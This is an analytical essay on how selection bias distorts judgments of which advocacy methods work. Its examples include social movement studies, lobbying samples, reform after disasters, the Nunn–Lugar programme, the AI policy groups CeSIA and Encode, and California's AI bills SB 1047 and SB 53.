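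Only one of the 20 communities produced an opposition movement, and it was mild and short-lived. The researchers counted 28 protests in all, 24 of them in that community, with no arrests, injuries or property damage. In almost a third of the communities, people came to welcome the project as a source of jobs. Their book, *Putting Social Movements in their Place*, says that a newcomer who read the research on movements might think American communities were "awash in protest activity".

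The sample is only twenty communities, so even if they were a random draw from similar ones, the true share that mobilise could be anywhere from almost none to about a quarter. The study also covers only whether people organise, not whether they win. Still, it is evidence against the hope of some AI campaigners that a serious threat will bring people onto the streets. McAdam thinks people must first come to see the threat as shared, and that movements usually grow when an existing organisation takes up the cause, as Black churches did in Montgomery, Alabama.

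In an earlier experiment that supports the same conclusion, William Gamson and two colleagues paid 33 groups to discuss a dispute between an oil company and a petrol station owner. The person running each session pressed the group harder and harder to take the company's side, until it was obvious that the research was a front. Slightly fewer than half the groups resisted. McAdam also thinks that most would-be movements die quickly if their first action doesn't clearly succeed, so a historian would find little trace of them.

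Gamson's best-known study sampled groups that had already organised. According to Fuller's *What Works?* (2005), he randomly chose 53 of the hundreds that had challenged the established order in the United States between 1800 and 1945. He counted 49 percent as successful, meaning that they won most or all of the new advantages they sought.

*The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni 1994) explains that Gamson also recorded whether a group's opponents accepted it as a legitimate spokesman. The two measures gave four possible results: a group could win both acceptance and new advantages, win advantages without acceptance, win acceptance and little else, or collapse with neither. Groups did better if they had a single issue rather than several, were centralised rather than split into factions, or used violence. Groups that suffered violence did worse.

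The result on violence is hard to reconcile with the American civil rights movement, which many people cite as proof that disciplined non-violence works. But the sample ended before that movement's major campaigns, and a large share of the groups in it were trade unions. Research on strikes is also inconsistent. Violence was associated with failure in studies of the United States and Italy, but with success in a study of France. A group may also have used force because it was already strong.

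Other researchers who reanalysed the 53 groups disagreed about the main conclusion. Jack Goldstone found in 1980 that organisation and tactics had no effect, and that success depended on broad national crises. A later team tried three versions of the sample, including one with Goldstone's corrections, and again found that internal splits and trying to replace opponents hurt a group's chances. If Goldstone is right, the choice between protest and private lobbying matters much less than being active when a crisis arrives. A sample chosen without regard to outcomes gives a fair count of wins and losses, but researchers can still disagree about what caused them.

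For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a study of inside work, Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues drew 98 issues at random from those that people were lobbying the US federal government about. Baumgartner (2008) counted 214 opposing sides and 2,221 important advocates, of whom 40 percent were government officials. The team interviewed more than 300 people and followed the issues for four years, according to Endeavors, a research magazine.

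Sixty percent of the campaigns failed to change policy. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between success and failure, which contradicts the familiar story that industries buy the laws they want. One reason, according to Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo*, is that each side tends to attract a varied coalition, so their resources roughly balance. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that a group could win with no money. A Cato Institute review of the book notes that money does get a group into the contest, and that the concerns of the poor are missing from Congress's agenda. A random sample of lobbied issues leaves those concerns out too.

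Famous lobbying fights are also unusual in their size. Baumgartner and Leech examined a separate random sample of 137 issues, using more than 19,000 lobbying reports. The median issue involved 15 interest groups, but eight issues involved more than 300 each. The busiest 5 percent of issues attracted over 45 percent of the lobbying, and the quietest half attracted less than 3 percent. Someone who studies only the AI bills that made headlines is studying the busiest issues. A think tank that gets two paragraphs of a draft strategy changed is probably working on a quieter issue, where there may be no organised opponent.

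European policy on GM crops is another of the famous cases that make Europe look more cautious than the United States. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener, Brendon Swedlow and colleagues tested that impression in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They drew risks at random from a long list and compared how strictly each side had regulated them since 1970. They found no significant average difference over the whole period, though Europe had become somewhat more cautious relative to the United States since about 1990. Europe did halt GM approvals, but that case is a poor guide to how it treats risks in general.

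Each of these samples has an entry condition, and some cases never meet it:

| Sample | What put a case on the list | What the list leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| McAdam and Boudet | A proposed energy project under federal review | Projects that developers dropped before review |
| Gamson | An organised group | Grievances that nobody organised around |
| *Lobbying and Policy Change* | Lobbying of the federal government | Issues without lobbyists |
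| Hammitt and colleagues | A risk that someone had already named | Risks that nobody had yet noticed |

The success rates are not comparable because Gamson's 49 percent covers only groups that had already organised, and 19 of McAdam and Boudet's 20 communities never did.

### Do disasters bring reform?

Many people who work on AI policy expect a "warning shot" to make strict rules possible. Whittlestone's advice to keep blueprints ready for the next incident depends partly on that expectation.

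People usually cite impressive cases. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points to the 1986 Chernobyl accident, after which governments agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. It also cites the attacks of 11 September 2001, which changed financial monitoring and security cooperation, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter banking rules. Other common examples are the thalidomide scandal, which brought tougher testing of new drugs, and the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, which helped bring about the Superfund clean-up law.

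But people remember these disasters partly because of the reforms that followed. A fair test would list disasters by size, regardless of what governments did next. *Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to this by starting with oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, and examining regulation afterwards. Even so, a disaster has to be well known before researchers think to compare it with Chernobyl, so obscure ones are still likely to be left out.

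Disasters that led to little reform are easy to find. Mass shootings in the United States regularly set off campaigns for stricter gun control, but Congress passed no major gun control law between 1994 and 2022.

COVID-19 is the most important counterexample for catastrophic risk policy. The official death toll exceeds 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19.2 to 36.3 million. Chatham House nevertheless concludes that the pandemic produced few or no lasting international mechanisms for dealing with similar threats. Governments did adopt a Pandemic Agreement, so a study that counted only adoption would record a success. But many important provisions are non-binding or missing from the agreement, including those on sharing vaccines fairly and paying for preparation.

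The same event can also count as a success at one level and a failure at another. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but hardly any international rules followed.

Chatham House deserves credit for including a failure. It argues that the response to the financial crisis worked because four conditions held:

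- The harm fell on all the major economies.
- Suitable institutions already existed.
- Experts understood the cause.
- Officials had the authority to act fast.

The chapter argues that the pandemic did not meet its four conditions for reform. This is plausible, but the chapter examines only three crises, so nobody can tell which of the four conditions mattered. The scoring is also disputable, since the pandemic hurt every major power too. A better test would score a new set of disasters on the four conditions before checking which disasters led to reform.

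A study of reform after disasters would also need a baseline, because policies change without disasters. In the lobbying sample, about 40 percent of campaigns saw some change in policy. If reform followed 40 percent of disasters over a similar period, that rate might be no higher than the rate for ordinary lobbied issues, though the reforms after a disaster could be much larger.

The existing cases show that a disaster can make it possible to pass a policy that was blocked before. They also give some support to preparing early, since Chatham House finds that crises mostly speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones. Writing a blueprint takes little work, so it could be worthwhile even if only one disaster in ten led to reform. Putting off a campaign until a disaster comes is much riskier, because nobody knows how likely a disaster is to lead to reform.

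### Technologies that nobody built

Lists of past campaigns can miss successes as well as failures, because a technology that campaigners helped to stop may look in hindsight as if it would have failed anyway. When a government stops a project early, engineers can't make it cheaper or more reliable, and the last cost estimates come from the prototype stage.

Sometimes a similar project elsewhere helps settle the question. Britain and France finished Concorde, a rival to the Boeing 2707, and it carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only their two national airlines bought it. That suggests the American airliner would have struggled commercially even without protesters, though its designers had planned to make it larger and faster than Concorde.

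GM crops are the opposite case. Farmers elsewhere planted them on a huge scale, so nobody can say that Europe merely passed up a useless product. Restraint is easiest to recognise when some countries don't adopt it, so the campaigns that succeeded most completely could be the hardest to find. If every country had stopped approving GM crops in 1998, people might now remember them as an expensive idea that never worked, and the campaign against them might not appear on anyone's list.

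To find them, a researcher would have to begin with technologies at the proposal stage. For example, they could take every project a government research agency funded in a given year and record what became of each. Most would probably have ended for ordinary reasons. The rest would give a better idea of how often people gave up something that could have worked.

### Campaigns that have not finished

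Transformer reported in December 2026, in *The strongest AI bills yet*, that members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

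Unfinished campaigns shouldn't be counted as successes or failures, but leaving them out can also distort the success rate. If two of ten campaigns have won, three have lost and five are still going, the success rate is 20 percent when the unfinished ones count as failures and 40 percent when they are left out. The final rate could be anywhere from 20 to 70 percent, depending on how many of those five win.

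Leaving out unfinished campaigns favours methods that work quickly. In a young field such as AI policy, the campaigns that have finished are mostly short. An executive order can come within months, while a treaty or a change in public opinion may take decades. The British campaign against the slave trade took twenty years to succeed, and would have looked like a failure halfway through.

One remedy is to judge every campaign over the same length of time. A researcher could include only campaigns that began at least four years ago and measure what share succeeded within four years of starting. Baumgartner's team did much the same by following every issue for four years. However, the newest campaigns, which may be the most similar to the next one, can't be included until they are four years old.

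The number of failures also depends on whether the researcher counts bills or campaigns. Any of the federal bills that members have introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A list of bills would record them as failures, even if their sponsors reintroduced the same text a week later. Supporters of AI regulation in California lost one bill and won with another the following year. Counting bills gives one defeat and one victory, while counting campaigns gives a single success.

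### The votes on data centres

A nearly complete count became available on 3 November 2026, when Americans voted on local measures to restrict data centres, the large buildings that house the computers behind AI. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota.

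Nobody picked these contests for their results, and voters decided every measure on the same day, so this set avoids two of the problems with lists of famous campaigns. The results are good evidence that local voters will usually restrict data centres when asked directly.

A run of ballot wins suggests that opponents usually win these votes, but it is much weaker evidence that opposing a data centre usually works, because only some disputes reach a ballot. State or local law has to allow the vote, and somebody has to get the measure onto the ballot, which opponents are more likely to try where they expect to win. In other places the council may have approved the project before anyone organised, or residents may have wanted the jobs, as they did in almost a third of McAdam and Boudet's communities. If developers proposed data centres in 400 communities, and opponents won 40 ballots but stopped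 nothing anywhere else, they could have won almost every vote while restricting data centres in only a tenth of the communities.

The missing disputes could also include some that the developer's opponents won. A developer who expects to lose a vote may withdraw, and a council may refuse permission without holding one.

With so few defeats, the results also can't show which campaign methods helped. If nearly everyone won, both the groups that knocked on doors and those that relied on leaflets won. The votes are weak evidence of public concern about catastrophe, since opponents mostly talked about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

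A better sample would start with applications to build. Researchers could list every data centre proposed in a set of states during one year, then find out where people objected, what the objectors did and whether the data centre was built. Planning records would supply most of the list, including proposals for which nobody came to the public meeting.

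## Which routes leave a record

Public campaigning and private lobbying leave different evidence, so a researcher who includes every success and failure can still misjudge how much each route mattered. For example, planning records would show who came to a public meeting about a data centre, but not who phoned the mayor the week before.

Protesters want attention, so news reports usually give the date of a march and the size of the crowd. An adviser who talks to a minister usually wants to avoid it, since ministers confide in people who keep quiet. The only evidence of their conversation may be a memo in a closed file or what the two of them remember years later. Even the reports that American lobbyists must file don't show what anyone said in a meeting or whether it changed a decision.

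Researchers may miss what insiders did. If officials rewrote a draft law after a private meeting, and a march took place the same month, a historian working from newspapers will find only the march.

The bias can also favour insiders, because people who helped to pass a famous law have more reason to write about it than people whose memo went unread. Suppose 20 groups protested and 20 others lobbied in private, and two groups of each kind succeeded. Newspapers covered all 20 protests, so a researcher correctly finds that protest worked 10 percent of the time. The two successful lobbying groups described their work in memoirs, but only three of the 18 that failed left any record. The researcher therefore finds five lobbying groups, two of them successful, and reports a success rate of 40 percent rather than 10.

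### The Nunn–Lugar programme

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up, and roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons were on its territory. The US Congress let the president spend part of the defence budget on helping to secure and dismantle them. The programme took its name from two senators, the Democrat Sam Nunn and the Republican Richard Lugar. By Lugar's count, it had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles by the end of 2009.

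The Nunn-Lugar case appeals to people who favour the inside route, because experts briefed a few senators in private and a plan that had seemed dead passed the Senate within a week. Soskis (2013) studied the case in *Nunn-Lugar Report* to learn what charitable foundations had contributed, and found participants' recollections among the most helpful sources. Researchers can check some of those recollections against newspapers and official records.

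The first proposal failed in public, so it is well documented. In August 1991, after hardliners failed to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, Representative Les Aspin proposed taking $1 billion from the defence budget for food and medicine. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Defense Funds Asked for Soviets*, the Pentagon objected immediately. Nunn had gone to Moscow after the coup attempt and wanted money to help control the weapons. In early November, he and Aspin, who chaired the Senate and House armed services committees, put a combined plan into that year's defence bill. Aspin warned that the plan would fail unless President Bush backed it, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported.

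Bush did not, and Nunn withdrew the plan on 13 November. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* attributes the defeat to the weak economy, voters' desire to have the money spent at home, and a Democrat's recent upset win in a Pennsylvania Senate election after a campaign that stressed domestic needs. It also cites the administration's refusal to say more than that it had "no objection" to the plan.

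Twelve days later the Senate passed a narrower version by 86 votes to 8. The evidence for what happened in between is much more mixed:

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Soviet officials visited Washington and asked for help in dismantling weapons | A senator's remarks in the debate of 25 November; later interviews |
| On 19 November Ashton Carter, who led a Harvard research centre, briefed Nunn and Lugar on a study of the danger | Participants' later accounts |
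| Carter and the senators' aides then drafted the new bill | Carter's later account, with some support from the bill's wording |
| On 21 November Nunn and Lugar held a breakfast for 16 senators | Lugar's remarks in the Senate four days later |
| Carter repeated his briefing there and changed senators' minds | Participants' later accounts |
| The Senate passed the plan on 25 November | Official list of votes; newspaper reports |

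Nunn and Lugar later called the change the most abrupt shift in Senate opinion they had ever experienced. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* supports their account, describing "startling reversals" at the time. The $700 million included $200 million that the Senate approved separately for an airlift of food and medicine.

But participants' memories failed on points that are easy to check. In a 1999 book that Soskis quotes, Carter and his colleague William Perry date the vote to 28 November and describe the plan as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The U.S. Senate's list of votes dates it to 25 November and shows that the plan amended a bill concerning a treaty on conventional forces. Carter and Perry also place the briefing in Nunn's office, while Nunn and Lugar place it in Lugar's. These discrepancies don't affect the explanation of why the plan passed,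 but they are a reason for caution about the participants' memories of what persuaded people, which nobody can look up.

A later writer can also make testimony seem firmer than it is. Soskis writes that several senators who had voted against the first plan changed their votes. The Senate's list of votes has none on the first plan, because Nunn withdrew it before one was held. According to Soskis's own summary, Nunn and Lugar wrote only that a number of senators changed their views. Two recorded votes would show which senators switched, but there is no record of a changed view unless the senator mentions it.

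#### What changed the senators' minds

Nunn and Lugar credit the briefing. They recalled that their colleagues, once they knew Carter's analysis, agreed that the danger mattered far more than public hostility to aiding the Soviets. The newspaper instead attributed the vote to an agreement between the two parties to stop using the issue against each other, and its report did not mention the briefing.

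The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) supports a third explanation. Senator Ted Stevens said that visiting Soviet scientists, led by a deputy minister, had made "a very, very compelling case" for help. According to Soskis, Lugar also stressed Russian leaders' warnings in a 1999 article.

The plan had also changed. Senator Connie Mack, one of its sponsors, told the Senate that they had made it workable by narrowing it. They had removed humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and arms workers. The president could decide whether to spend the money, but first had to certify that the recipients were meeting conditions such as obeying arms control agreements. The briefing, the truce, the Soviet visits and the redrafting all came within a few weeks, so the vote alone can't show which mattered most.

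Another part of the story is missing because a participant agreed to keep it secret. Carter and Perry write that the nuclear danger was not the only reason some senators at the breakfast gave their support, and that Nunn swore Carter to secrecy about the "horse trading". Historians can therefore describe the briefing in detail but not the deals. A study based on these memoirs will tend to overstate the effect of expert analysis and understate what the sponsors had to give in return for support.

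The documents do help to show that the Harvard study influenced the bill's wording. Soskis left open how much of the study went into the bill. In the debate, Nunn summarised the study's main conclusion as three dangers: nuclear weapons could end up under unstable new authorities, someone could steal, sell or use them, or they could spread to other countries. The bill's opening findings list the same three dangers in almost the same words. This fits Carter's claim that he helped to draft the bill, but it doesn't show that the study won any votes or that Nunn needed it to act, since his first plan had already offered help with storing and dismantling weapons.

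Records from the time can also contradict each other. The Los Angeles Times reported that the White House supported the new version. But during the debate Nunn said he had heard neither opposition nor support from the administration, and the Republican leader, Bob Dole, said he was not certain of its position. The White House may have declared its support only after the vote, or the reporter may have treated a lack of opposition as support.

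#### Who gets the credit

Much of the published history comes from people and organisations with a stake in it. The Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, paid for the Harvard study, and its president, David Hamburg, brought Carter and the senators together. A Carnegie publication later said the study "shook up the policy establishment". NTI (2012), a brochure on how the law passed, comes from an organisation that Nunn co-founded. Carter and Perry both later became secretary of defence.

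An account can be true even if its author has a stake in the story, and some of these authors credited others. Carter and Perry acknowledge that the senators' aides were already working on a similar scheme at the time of the briefing. This is easier to believe than a boast because it makes their own contribution look smaller. Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that his interest went back to arms talks in Geneva in 1986. When Nunn withdrew the first plan, he told reporters that he would try again early in 1992, though he feared that election-year politics would defeat it.

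Soskis concludes that a similar law might have passed without the study, but almost certainly not as fast, which seems about right. The evidence suggests that the experts helped two senators who already wanted to act, and gave them a clear statement of the danger at a useful moment. It doesn't support the claim that a briefing alone changed the Senate's position. Congress later reduced the sum, and the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package* gives the final limits as $400 million for dismantling weapons and $100 million for the airlift.

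### Private work on AI policy

Historians of Nunn–Lugar have had decades to collect memoirs and interviews. Recent AI policy work has produced far fewer of either, so outsiders depend heavily on what advocates choose to tell them.

In a 2026 post, a co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) argued that people who follow AI governance see only part of it. He wrote that about 70 percent of CeSIA's work is private, mostly memos and letters to a single policymaker. He guessed that perhaps 90 percent of the policy work inside governments is largely invisible. He also listed major AI governance outcomes that he credited to people working in ministries and international bodies. He had started out in public campaigning and at first found private work "slightly distasteful", so he was not just defending the only method he knew.

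The 70 percent figure describes how one organisation spends its effort. It doesn't show that the private work produced 70 percent of the organisation's results, or that other groups divide their effort the same way.

A reader who works in French AI policy doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes the post seemed to claim, and said such influence is very hard to measure. The co-founder replied that he had presented the list as open questions and often did not know who was responsible. He then edited the post to say that CeSIA was absent from the vast majority of the rooms where these decisions were made. He claimed only results that people could check, or would soon be able to, including specific amendments to an international reporting framework for AI companies and a section of a UNESCO draft on limits for AI.

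CeSIA says it worked to get a question about protecting whistleblowers into a questionnaire. Anyone can confirm that the questionnaire contains the question, but to show that CeSIA's work put it there, a researcher would need the earlier drafts, CeSIA's dated messages and some idea of who else was asking for it.

A colleague suggested that outside pressure might have made officials willing to listen. The co-founder partly agreed, saying that press coverage had made many meetings possible but that someone still had to hold them. CeSIA itself combines public and private methods. It uses a public poll showing nine-to-one support in France for limits on AI to assure political advisers in private that they can safely back the idea. There is a public record of the poll but not of the conversations in which it may have mattered.

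The same critic also argued that nothing corrects private work when it is bad. A public campaign that makes a false claim will attract criticism and may lose its reputation. But if only three or four people in a government matter, a clumsy adviser could damage their trust in the whole field without anyone else finding out. Advisers who want to keep their access may also avoid raising unwelcome subjects. In response to a related worry about inexperienced people playing politics, the co-founder said that CeSIA takes advice from people with political experience and tries to be useful to officials before pressing its own message. He also accepted that advisers must eventually say what they believe or risk becoming sycophants. These habits are sensible but depend on CeSIA and its chosen advisers noticing their own mistakes.

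One of CeSIA's main measures of success is how often official documents cite its recommendations. Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI objected that officials adopt only wording they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that the officials have influenced the adviser. The co-founder takes this seriously and lists it among the limits of inside work. He replies that an acceptable proposal can still be one that nobody has thought of, and that modest rules such as compulsory incident reporting have a real chance of passing and would be better than nothing. That is a good argument for making such proposals, but not for measuring success by citations, because the count would rise just as much if CeSIA recommended things that officials were about to do anyway.

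Sneha Revanur, who founded the American advocacy group Encode, gave a participant's account of more public work in a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She counts AI safety laws in California and New York among Encode's victories, and says the group helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws by bringing together conservatives, actors and mothers whose children had died after using AI companions. She argues that some of these groups would not have found each other without active coordination.

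Much of Encode's work is easy to document. It sponsored bills and opposed OpenAI's restructuring in a court filing. OpenAI later subpoenaed Encode's general counsel at his home, and the story brought the group more attention than it had ever had. But the claim about the coalition rests largely on Revanur's judgement. She also says that her opponents could not agree on what should replace the state laws. That disagreement might have been enough to stall the opponents.

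Revanur is open about Encode's failures. The group began as a network of student volunteers and changed course because their energy was hard to turn into results. She says it often puts a lot of resources into things that don't work. Her motto for uncertain conditions is "if you do everything, you will win". That may be good advice for a campaigner, but it doesn't help a researcher work out which of Encode's many activities produced a win.

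Both accounts end with an appeal for more support. The CeSIA co-founder warns funders that they may be neglecting invisible work, and Revanur calls AI advocacy one of the field's most under-resourced areas. They could both be right, but neither statement is independent evidence.

### When the histories disagree

A researcher who compares many campaigns can't search the archives for every one and has to rely on histories that other people have written. Historians disagree about what happened and why, so the researcher can usually find one whose version fits the theory under test. The political scientist Ian Lustick warned in *History, Historiography, and Political Science* (1996) that this is a form of selection bias, even if the researcher chose the cases perfectly. With Nunn–Lugar, someone who thinks expert advice shapes policy could cite Carter and Perry, while someone who thinks politicians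 respond to party interests could cite the newspaper's story about a truce.

Lustick suggested several remedies. A researcher can work within one school of historians and explain why, try to explain why the historians disagree, rely on points that opposing schools accept, or tell readers how they chose between conflicting accounts. The last takes little work. A researcher studying Nunn–Lugar could say in a paragraph that they prefer the senators' explanation, and what would change if the newspaper's were right.

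Agreement between accounts is useful evidence only if the accounts are independent. A National Defense University case study of Nunn–Lugar quotes the senators' sentence about the effect of Carter's analysis. Sara Kutchesfahani's doctoral dissertation on the subject cites that case study, and Soskis draws on both. A reader could easily count these as three separate sources for the briefing's influence, though much of the evidence comes from the same few people.

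For *Artists of the Possible* (2014), Matt Grossmann collected 268 books and articles on the history of American domestic policy since 1945, instead of choosing among a few. They covered 790 significant policy changes, and he recorded whom and what their authors credited. Most of the credit went to people within government and the interest groups that worked with them. Interest groups received some of the credit for about half the changes, while public opinion and media coverage received credit much less often.

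This is better evidence for the inside route than any single memoir, because with hundreds of authors, one historian's favourite theory has little effect on the total. But the tally can't remove a bias that most of the historians share. If historians of policy usually interview former officials and read government papers, they will usually find that officials and their contacts mattered. Another hundred histories written in the same way would make the result look more certain without making it more accurate.

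Grossmann's tally also covers only policies that governments adopted, so it can't show how often interest groups' attempts succeed. Most of the failed campaigns in Baumgartner's random sample of lobbying issues would never appear in a history of enacted laws.

### Judging advocates over many campaigns

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt proposed a way around some of these problems in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011). They argue that the result of one campaign can't show how skilled the advocates were, because politics is unpredictable and an election or a scandal can decide the outcome regardless of skill. They advise funders to judge advocates over the long run, as an investor judges a whole portfolio, and to ask how well a group adapts and what influence others in its field think it has.

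The approach suits inside work. If officials and rival groups, asked separately over several years, keep naming CeSIA as a group they listen to, a funder doesn't have to decide whether CeSIA was responsible for a particular sentence in a UNESCO draft. A group may also find it harder to exaggerate its part in ten successes than in one, because more people could contradict it.

But luck evens out only over many attempts. Suppose one group has a 30 percent chance of winning each campaign and a weaker one has a 10 percent chance. After four campaigns each, the weaker group has about a 40 percent chance of having won at least as many as the stronger one. After 20 each, that chance falls to about 7 percent. Encode is six years old, and the co-founder of CeSIA had worked on governance for about two years when he wrote his post. Groups like these may have to ask for money long before they have run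 20 serious campaigns.

The count also has to include failures, which a group that works in private can easily leave out. The group could address this by telling its funder what it is asking for, and from whom, before officials decide. The funder could keep the list confidential and still learn how many requests failed. Counting small requests, such as changes to a questionnaire, would produce a longer record more quickly, but a group that is good at winning these may not be good at getting a treaty signed.

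## Comparing a bill that failed with one that passed

Judging a group over many campaigns takes years. It is quicker to compare two campaigns that were nearly alike but ended differently, and ask what set them apart. Two California bills on the safety of the most advanced AI models are an unusually close pair. State Senator Scott Wiener was the lead author of both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

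### The method of difference

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), called this kind of comparison the method of difference. It requires one case in which the outcome occurred and one in which it did not, with only one other difference between them. If that difference came before the outcome, it must be the cause or an indispensable part of the cause. For example, if two identical seedlings have the same soil, light and water, and only the one given fertiliser thrives, the fertiliser must be the reason.

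Sekhon explains that the method attracts researchers who have few cases because, if its assumptions hold, two observations are enough to identify a cause, while statistical methods need many more.

Mill himself thought politics could never supply the two cases, and he used a debate about tariffs as his example. If two nations differed only in that one had higher tariffs and was richer, the comparison would prove that tariffs help create wealth. But two nations alike in everything else would also have the same tariffs, because a country's laws grow out of its interests, opinions and habits. A difference in tariffs is therefore a sign of other differences, any of which might affect wealth.

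The same is true of bills. Whatever led Wiener to write a milder bill in 2025 could also have changed how Newsom responded.

### What changed between the two bills

Both bills covered "frontier" models, meaning those that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Both were meant to prevent disasters such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon.

Wiener had softened SB 1047 before it reached Newsom. Maria Bustamante, writing in a European legal newsletter, notes that he dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury in August 2024, after advice from industry. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), was still demanding. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a chemical weapon, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable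 risk of it.

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators just before the final votes, calls it "very light-touch". Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the law sets no standard for how good the plan has to be.

The bills and the circumstances around them differed in at least seven ways:

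| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers | Reasonable care, the ability to shut a model down, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours | A published safety plan, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | For violations that cause or threaten serious harm, up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeats; also damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
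| Company positions | OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed it | Anthropic supported it; several trade groups opposed it or demanded changes |
| Governor's expert report | None | Published in June 2025 |
| Federal politics | President Biden's executive order on AI was in force | President Trump had rescinded the order; Congress had failed to block state AI laws |
| Public opinion | A sponsor claimed overwhelming support | Unclear whether it had changed |
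| Advocates' tactics | Seek binding safety duties | Build on the governor's report and accept a narrower bill |

SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million. The penalty in SB 53 is a tenth of that or less.

Public opinion is the hardest row to fill in. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) gives the view of one of SB 1047's sponsors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48 percent were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38 percent were optimistic or excited. But the survey came before both bills, so it can't show whether opinion changed between them. A researcher still has to keep public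 opinion on the list, because an unmeasured change could have mattered.

Legislators voted almost identically on the two bills. The Senate's final votes were 30–9 for SB 1047 and 29–8 for SB 53, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16 and SB 53 by a provisional count of 45–7. The Senate's earlier 37–0 vote for SB 53, in May 2025, is poor evidence that the bill was much more popular, because Wiener had not yet expanded it into a major transparency bill. He still had not done so in July, when Bennett (2025) wrote *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*.

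The legislature approved both bills, so the comparison has to explain why one man made two different decisions. If the outcome were approval by the legislature, there would be no failure to compare.

### Explanations that fit

The simplest explanation is that Newsom signed the second bill because it required less of developers. Wiener kept narrowing SB 53 to meet objections. He removed audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise what the company and many other leading developers were already doing. A governor has little reason to fear that such a law will drive companies away.

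But the concessions of August 2024 did not save SB 1047, so this explanation works only if they were too small. It also fits poorly with the reasons Newsom gave. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest models and ignored whether they were being used in high-risk settings. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and also ignores the setting. Perhaps these were not his main reasons, or they mattered less to him in a milder law.

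Another explanation is that the coalition changed. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, describes staunch resistance to SB 1047 from Silicon Valley. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* adds that SB 1047 worried prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. In 2025, a leading AI company wanted Newsom to sign the later bill.

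In its letter, however, Anthropic attributes its support to the bill's content, praising SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". If Wiener won Anthropic's support by weakening the bill, then weakening it may have helped it pass partly by creating the new coalition. In that case, a researcher who counted the weaker bill and the new coalition as separate causes would count part of the same effect twice.

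The defeat of SB 1047 may also have helped SB 53 pass. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study of how California should regulate frontier AI, and Wiener built SB 53 on their report. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) quotes Wiener thanking Newsom for convening the group and helping to refine the bill. Revanur, whose group sponsored both bills, thinks SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to pass.

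Yet Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for or against any bill, and SB 53 departs from their advice. They stressed independent evaluation, but Wiener dropped the audits. They also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, and the trade groups quoted that passage against SB 53. The report's advice may have mattered less than the chance it gave Newsom to sign an AI safety law without seeming to reverse himself.

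Finally, federal politics had changed. In the veto message, Newsom pointed to guidance being prepared by a federal AI safety institute and wrote that California might well need to act alone if Congress did not. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, gave the lack of national AI safety standards as a reason for California to offer a model. This is consistent with his veto message a year earlier, although governors choose reasons that make their decisions look principled.

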